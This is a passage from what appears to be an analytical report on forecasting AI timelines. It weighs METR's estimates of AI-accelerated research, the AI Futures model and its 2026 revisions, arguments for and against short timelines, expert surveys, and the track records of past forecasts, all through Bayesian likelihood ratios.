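| The company | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 11% |
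| Informal staff poll | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 6% |

The last row gives staff polls little weight, and METR treats them much the same way. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

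A forecaster also can't multiply the company's likelihood ratio by the assessor's, because METR worked from data that Anthropic chose to share, and an error in that data could make both wrong. Once the company has reported a doubling, an assessor's confirmation warrants a ratio below the 8 in the table.

Self-interest can also make a company understate a speed-up, since admitting to a "dramatic acceleration" invites scrutiny of its safety measures. The strength of Anthropic's August statement as evidence against a doubling of progress therefore depends on what the company was inclined to report. If it were simply keen to report a doubling, it might have said "not yet" 10% of the time if progress had doubled and 80% of the time if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.13, which is fairly strong evidence against a doubling. If it was more reluctant, and those figures were 50%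 and 95%, the ratio would be 0.53, which is only weak evidence. What METR later saw in the private version supports the second interpretation.

### Greenblatt's fourfold gain

Greenblatt made his prediction in response to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, long before METR's investigation. He said that if productivity at Anthropic had truly risen fourfold, his median for "parity" between AI and human researchers would move from five years away to about two and a half. He would update mainly because it would mean AI was more capable than he had realised, and only partly because it would speed up further progress.

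Nobody has since measured productivity in his sense, but he gives a formula that lets us estimate it from the pace of progress. Let L be how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Then

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below 1 because research also needs computing power for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. A fourfold gain makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a gain of about 5.3. According to Greenblatt, doubling would take a gain of about 8 under the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic suggested that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, or about 40 if that gain really was fourfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this.

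If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Solving the formula in reverse then gives a gain of about 4.2. In April, Greenblatt's best guess was 1.55. His "decisive" evidence may therefore have arrived about six months after he described it.

This estimate is very uncertain. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which give gains of about 14-fold and 3.1-fold. If we use the 1.4-fold acceleration that includes other companies' models, the gain is only about twofold. A fourfold gain in October is less surprising than one in April would have been, because the models had improved in between.

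In the earlier example about full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, a confirmed fourfold gain had a likelihood ratio of 6. But the gain was improbable either way (12% with full automation by then, 2% without), so evidence for it has to be very reliable to change the forecast much. Suppose METR would get a result like this with probability 0.7 if the gain were real and 0.2 if it were not. The result would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 for full automation, which would raise a 30% forecast to 35%. If the probability of a false alarm were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 2.0 and the forecast would rise to 47%.

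Better measurements could therefore matter as much as further progress. Greenblatt asked for careful surveys of employees who understand exactly what the question means, ideally run by a third party. The Slack polls fall well short of that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

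## Arguments and forecasting models as evidence

Most of Cotra's reasons for revising her forecast in 2022 came from further thought, and other forecasters have moved their dates by years after reading an essay or fixing a model. This is puzzling because an argument, such as the point that AI might automate AI research before it automates anything else, contains no new observation.

### Why an argument can change a probability

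Standard Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs. If they did, hearing a valid argument would never change their minds.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a closely related difficulty, the problem of old evidence, in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But everyone was already certain of the shift (E), so P(E) was 1, and P(E | H) was 1 too, where H is general relativity. Bayes' rule then gives P(H | E) = P(H), so the shift doesn't make the theory any more probable.

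Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that his theory implies the shift. Because this was new to him, it could raise his probability for the theory. Similarly, a forecaster may have known for years that AI companies employ programmers and that AI is getting better at programming, without considering what follows from the two together.

We can treat this kind of discovery as an event, "I studied the argument and found it convincing", and give it a likelihood ratio:

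P(convinced | conclusion true) / P(convinced | conclusion false)

An argument's likelihood ratio depends on the reader as well as the argument. If a reader finds arguments of a certain kind convincing 60% of the time when their conclusions are true and 30% of the time when they are false, being convinced by one has a ratio of 2 and should raise a 5% prior to 9.5%. Being unconvinced has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, and should lower the same prior to 2.9%. For a mathematician checking a short proof, the ratio could be in the thousands, because false theorems rarely have proofs that survive checking. Arguments about the future of AI have convinced intelligent people of opposite conclusions, so their ratios must usually be much smaller.

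A very persuasive speaker reduces the ratio further. If the speaker would convince this reader 90% of the time when right and 80% of the time when wrong, being convinced has a ratio of only 1.1. Remaining unconvinced has a ratio of 0.5, so it is more informative.

### Selected arguments

An argument's likelihood ratio also depends on how the argument reached the reader. Suppose 20 considerations bear on whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030. Each has a 60% chance of favouring arrival by 2030 if it will happen, and a 40% chance if it won't. One consideration picked at random that favours arrival by 2030 has a ratio of 1.5. Five picked at random that all favour it have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which raises a 5% prior to 29%.

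Now suppose a friend has gone through all 20 and tells you five that favour 2030. At least five such considerations would almost certainly exist if the claim were true, and would have a 95% chance of existing if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, which raises the 5% prior to 5.3%. The five arguments are the same as before, but this time you would probably have heard five whether or not the claim was true.

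In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Demski says his forecasts have depended heavily on whom he last talked to. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. A forecaster who can predict that the next conversation will shorten their timeline should already have shortened it, so at least some of these swings must be overreactions. Demski could correct for them by writing down both sets of arguments and judging them together.

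Selection is hard to avoid because the people who study these arguments mostly know each other; Mother Jones describes AI safety researchers as a small world. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that the same arguments can also be counted again as apparently independent evidence. In their example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the case for a coming "Singularity" made by Ray Kurzweil and others and relied instead on surveys of AI experts, many of whom had probably absorbed the Singularity arguments.

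### Mixing an inside view with an outside view

A forecaster who finds an argument or model fairly convincing doesn't have to adopt its conclusion outright. They can give it a weight w, between 0 and 1, and combine its estimate with an outside-view estimate:

overall probability = w × inside-view estimate + (1 − w) × outside-view estimate

Here w is the probability that the inside-view model is the right one to use. If w is 0.2 and the two estimates for transformative AI by 2030 are 50% and 2%, the overall probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or 11.6%.

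New evidence can change w as well as the estimates. Suppose the forecaster sees something four times as likely under the inside-view model as under the outside view. The odds on the inside-view model rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so w becomes 0.5 and the overall probability becomes 26%. The evidence multiplies the odds on the model by 4, but it multiplies the odds of transformative AI by the given date by only about 2.7. Further evidence of this kind can't raise the overall probability above 50%, because that is the inside-view model's own estimate.

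Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has pointed out that a forecaster's final probability may come mostly from models other than the one they favour. For example, a sceptic might give a weight of 0.6 to a model that puts the probability of transformative AI by 2030 at 1%, and 0.2 each to two models that put it at 20% and 30%. The total is 10.6%, of which the favoured model contributes only 0.6 percentage points. Yet if asked to explain the forecast, the sceptic will probably describe the favoured model.

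The formula also helps interpret the adjustments that modellers make to their own results. In August 2026, the AI Futures model with Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. AI Futures Project reports that Halstead, one of the model's builders, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would get those figures by giving the model a weight of 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 to an alternative with probabilities of 20% and 40%. Other combinations would also fit, but he clearly trusts the model a lot.

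### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report was the most influential timelines model of its day. It forecast when someone could afford the computing power to train a brain-like system. It counted better algorithms as extra computing power and called the total "effective compute". Its median date for transformative AI was 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, criticized the whole approach of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power in 2021. He argued that AI developers don't build minds the way evolution did, so the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, which depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. He also pointed out that the median forecast was 30 years away, about where forecasters had always tended to put it. If a method would produce "30 years" whether AI was near or far, its output has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

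Karnofsky replied that he used the report to set a bound on the date and didn't need it to get the year right. If training a brain-sized system by brute force becomes affordable around the middle of the century, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. This is a good reply to anyone confident that transformative AI is a century away, but it does much less to support a date of 2030, because it doesn't show that a cleverer method is close.

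Later models kept the idea of effective compute and added the effect of AI on AI research. One of them, by Davidson, forecast AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project says computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that the same model with newer data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Only people who accept the model have reason to move their own forecasts that far in response to the newer data.

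### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures model, released in December 2025, uses a trend in what AI systems can do instead of the comparison with the brain. Its first stage forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. In the original version, the user extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length they think an automated coder needs.

This trend slows if growth in chips, investment or research staff slows, and speeds up as AI helps with AI research. The modellers reason that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the time horizon infinite. Steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon, so the trend may also speed up for this reason.

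The second stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model runs many simulations with different parameter values, many of which are guesses.

In the third stage, a lot depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. Call the ratio between successive doubling times b. If the first doubling takes T, then n doublings take

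T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

The model behind *AI 2027* had a central value of about 0.7 for b, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings then take about ten months. In the December model's median case, better research taste alone gives a b of 1.2, and ten doublings with the same first doubling time take six and a half years. The full December model is faster because it also includes growing computing power. In 38% of its simulations, b is below 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last.

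### What was wrong with the AI 2027 version

In 2025, the blogger titotal criticised the earlier timelines model for assuming faster-than-exponential growth with little justification. This assumption matters so much because, if each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short it is today.

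The forecast date then depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the main measurement, the starting horizon. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 31 months. Starting from one minute instead adds less than seven months, whereas with steady doubling it would add about 27.

In December, AI Futures Project acknowledged other faults in its old model, which had implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's median parameters, fixing these and other problems moved the predicted arrival of the "superhuman coder" (a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder) from January 2027 to December 2031.

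| Change to the model | Approximate effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of this five-year shift came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. The project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had. Most of the shift corrected earlier mistakes, so someone who had never relied on the old model had no reason to move their forecast by five years.

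Lifland's forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the model. When the old model gave a median of December 2028, his own was 2030, to allow for errors he hadn't found. The new model gave late 2030, and his median was mid-2032 for the same reason. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder was less than five years away, but he thought this was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, which lengthened his timeline.

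The title of *AI 2027* is a poor guide to what its writers expected. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that the median had moved later by publication. The whole team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median.

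### The 2026 revisions

Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would shorten his timeline if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. He would also shorten it if benchmark trends kept up their pace, though he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. By April he had brought his median for an automated coder forward to mid-2028, and AI Futures Project reports that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

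The August revision changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one from revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. The second is their favourite. Let u be the speed-up, so that u − 1 is the gain over working without AI. If this gain doubles every D months, then

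months until an automated coder = D × log₂( (u at automated coding − 1) / (u today − 1) )

Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the speed-up is 2 today and will be 20 when coding is fully automated, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the same calculation with other inputs, counting from mid-August 2026.

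| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up at automated coding | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second trial of software developers, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Using 1.04 moves the date by only about two years. The doubling time is harder to defend, because it relies on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably exaggerate, but argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't greatly affect the trend. However, the two surveys covered different groups, and the first group was 30 of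 the heaviest users of Claude Code.

All three methods gave similar dates, but they share the same projections of computing power, and the same people chose the parameters for all three. Those people admit that they may have steered towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before choosing his numbers. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident. If similar dates had a probability of 0.8 with sound methods and 0.6 with parameters unconsciously chosen to match, the agreement would favour soundness by only 1.3 to 1.

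A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts hadn't converged, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Two people who share a model and see the same data would normally converge, unless the data barely affect the parameters they disagree about. Another reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecast and was told that it hadn't, because the forecasting model already accounts for more powerful systems every few months.

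The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were unclear on this, so any difference between them and the August forecasts could be partly due to the change in the question.

The latest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. All of them now think one will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

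If a forecaster's probability for the end of 2027 rose from 30% in August to 60%, the implied likelihood ratio would be 3.5. Earlier in this report, METR's measurement of a doubled pace had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for transformative AI by 2030, assuming that fast progress still left a 60% chance of missing that date. In the AI Futures model, a faster pace brings the next improvements sooner, and those improvements raise the pace again. People who accept this feedback loop should update more on the same measurement.

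The November revision also depends heavily on a single source, METR's estimate. In August, the group judged that AI progress overall was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the speed-up from AI was one of the measures furthest behind. By November that measure was ahead, largely because METR's estimate had replaced weaker evidence. At the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. Zvi notes that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need in order to judge how far the trend can continue.

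In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but think it very unlikely that these would overturn the conclusion. Outsiders have few ways to check this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends that independent institutions test influential forecasting models as they test climate models.

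### Demski's case for short timelines and Benson-Tilsen's case against

The AI Futures model assumes that current methods, or ones that AI companies will soon find, can produce transformative AI. Benson-Tilsen doubts this. In his dialogue with Demski, he says he understands Demski to give about a 50% chance to rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and he can't see what justifies that much confidence.

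Demski first argued that language models had improved from roughly primary-school writing in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that stopping there would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski agreed that this defeats the argument as he had stated it. Progress up to human level is about equally likely whether or not there is a ceiling there, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

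He then gave a better argument. Training a model to imitate text limits it to what people write. Training it on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Training it on problems with checkable answers raises the limit again, because no human has to supply or judge the answer. Companies had made both changes in about four years, so he expected them to find more such changes when they next got stuck.

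Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, thinks that a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that people have so far found only a few. He argues that children mostly work out the concept of a chair themselves and then learn the word, whereas language models take their concepts from people. He also notes that the models are weak on truly novel tasks and need much more data than a person does. He accepts that AI can do more and more tasks, but asks why that trend should extend to tasks that require original ideas.

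Demski agreed about the weaknesses but doubted that they were fundamental. In a competition called the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a child hears. An audience member at their live debate objected that Demski was only fixing one known flaw at a time and should expect others that nobody had named yet. He replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. He added that AI needs only enough human abilities to take over AI research, after which it could work on the remaining flaws itself.

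This last reply is Demski's best, but it assumes that AI can do the research without the originality Benson-Tilsen thinks it lacks. The saturation of very hard mathematics benchmarks since then counts against the view that language models fail on unfamiliar problems. Benson-Tilsen could answer that solving a stated problem is easier than inventing the concepts a new field needs. If an AI system came up with a new research direction that human experts then adopted, that would be better evidence for deciding between their views.

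### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks neither side has enough evidence for a narrow forecast. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, or that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He starts from the premise that well-informed people disagree widely and that nobody has found evidence that settles the matter.

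His range is less sceptical than it sounds. If it follows a lognormal curve, with a 10% chance of less than 3 years and a 10% chance of more than 100, the median is about 17 years. The probability is about 18% within five years and 34% within ten. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the five-year probability from 18% to 47%.

Ord also points out that people with short timelines have broad distributions too. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution at the time as giving 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later dates. Much of the public argument about whose median is right is therefore between people whose forecasts overlap.

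One objection is that disagreement alone doesn't justify a wide range, because some forecasters may have studied the evidence more carefully or have better information, and averaging them with everyone else loses that advantage. The November revision is a test case, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues believe METR's report justifies putting more than half of their probability for one milestone on a single year. Someone who thinks the report has a one in three chance of being badly wrong should keep a range closer to Ord's.

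### What people mean by an "outside view"

Many people would defend broad or long timelines by appealing to the outside view. In 2021 Kokotajlo advised people to stop using the term, because they had come to use it not only for base rates but also for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Research supports using base rates in some settings, but he objected that people were giving the other methods the same credibility because they shared the name. He suggested that people name the method they are using.

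The advice matters for the mixture formula because outside-view estimates can vary widely. Davidson's calendar-year calculation gives AGI about a 1% chance by 2030. Extrapolating a trend is also an outside view in the looser sense. In December 2025, AI Futures Project calculated that if AI companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. We learn little from someone who gives 80% of their weight to "the outside view" unless they say which of these they mean.

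The argument for keeping the term is that it reminds people to distrust a detailed story, and people who stop using it may lose that habit. Kokotajlo's advice still allows people to use base rates, as long as they defend their choice of cases.

### Disagreement about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the choice of cases reflects deeper beliefs about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology over long periods, while weak skeptics make such forecasts and expect slower growth.

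Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead we can predict technology, and whether its growth is exponential or levels off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then flattening, but believes a new technology always takes over in time to keep overall progress exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks overall progress will flatten too.

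Extrapolating exponentials and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated an exponential law and expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini are right that no observation could change the mind of someone who thinks the transformation is inevitable, since Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1. But the weak versions of both views make different predictions about the next few years, so evidence can favour one over the other. Measurement can now partly answer even the question of whether growth levels off. One study they cite supports the sceptics by finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which means research effort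 has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. The AI Futures model has parameters for whether AI can supply much more effort than that and whether ideas get harder to find faster in AI research than in other fields, and new data can change both.

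## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

Someone who can't decide between Kokotajlo's arguments, Benson-Tilsen's and Ord's could ask what most experts think, or check whose earlier forecasts came true.

### The newest surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It released its latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the evidence in the previous sections existed. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042.

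The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs a regular panel called LEAP. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May.

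Metaculus has two well-known questions on AGI. The harder one also requires robotic skills. The medians below come from its list of AGI questions in late July 2026.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
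| LEAP, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |

The LEAP medians need adjusting because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts consider only 80% likely. On that condition, they give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with 50% not reached until the late 2050s.

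In another LEAP question, which is closer to transformative AI, experts forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they give a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That makes about a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, even though the median expert gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of this gap comes from comparing an average with a median, but AI could also transform the world without beating top professionals at everything.

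A looser definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that can match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of these, 22% said such AI already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It was a small online poll, and more than half the respondents also said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

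### Another person's forecast as evidence

We can treat another person's forecast as an observation with a likelihood ratio. Suppose you put transformative AI by 2030 at 5% and a panel of experts says 30%. If the panel is well calibrated and knows everything you know, you should adopt its 30%, which implies a ratio of about 8. But if a panel like this would say 30% half the time when transformative AI is coming by 2030, and a quarter of the time when it isn't, the ratio is only 2, and your 5% becomes 9.5%.

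A forecast's likelihood ratio is smaller if the panel relied on information you already have. If the panel formed its view from METR's chart and AI companies' revenues, and you have already updated on both, you learn from its forecast only how other people interpret them. A second panel that has read the same articles adds even less. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power are not fully independent either, because people on Metaculus read the surveys and the models, and modellers read Metaculus. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because all three show it independently.

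The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the evidence does. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a date 56 years later when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Analysts also have to use judgment when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

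A question's wording can also change what its answers mean. An early LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The experts' figure for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as a probability. The blogger titotal analysed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone sure that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and that everyone will recognise it. The institute corrected its wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

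Self-selection may be the hardest problem to correct. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The wording and dates also differed, but people who attend an event on AI risk are more likely to be worried about it.

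Surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the top AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its own sample contains too few company researchers, because the companies now publish less. Including more of these researchers would probably make the 2042 date earlier. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to trust them more. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so some of these researchers would expect it soon whatever the evidence.

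Some differences between researchers seem to have little to do with evidence about AI. The first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a large gap between the forecasts of researchers from Asia and those from North America. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in its forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A single expert's forecast is therefore a poor substitute for a survey of many experts.

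### Scoring the two camps against each other

Past forecasts provide a more direct test. If one group gave an event a 10% chance and another gave it 30%, and the event happened, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the second group. If it didn't happen, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, in favour of the first. The group that gives an unlikely event a higher probability therefore gains much more if the event happens than it loses if it doesn't.

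The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters had each assigned to the results AI actually achieved on three benchmarks, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

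| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in favour of experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But better language models caused all four, so someone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to miss every one. If the four results together provide only as much evidence as one typical result, the ratio is about 2.8. The true ratio is probably closer to 2.8 than to 65.

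These results also surprised the experts, who had given them an average probability of about 25%. A third group that had given each result 60% would have beaten the experts by a likelihood ratio of more than 2 on a typical question.

The experts may also have done better on AI because experts tend to expect faster progress in their own field, a tendency that would have hurt them on climate technology. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member did better than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

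### Later forecasts

In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss was smaller than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

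The next spring, LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the medians, because they don't show how much probability each group gave to the actual result.

These surveys also show that the superforecasters, who used to expect slower progress than the experts, now expect faster progress. They forecast an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast, and their median date for AGI is three years earlier. The 2022 results favour that year's experts over that year's superforecasters, so we can't use them to decide which group to trust in 2026.

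Another survey lets us compare short and long timelines directly. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts of that year's AI progress from 421 people. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The median was too high on one software benchmark (88% forecast, 81% actual) and too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% forecast, 82% actual).

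Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore gave a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two groups. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals included this figure.

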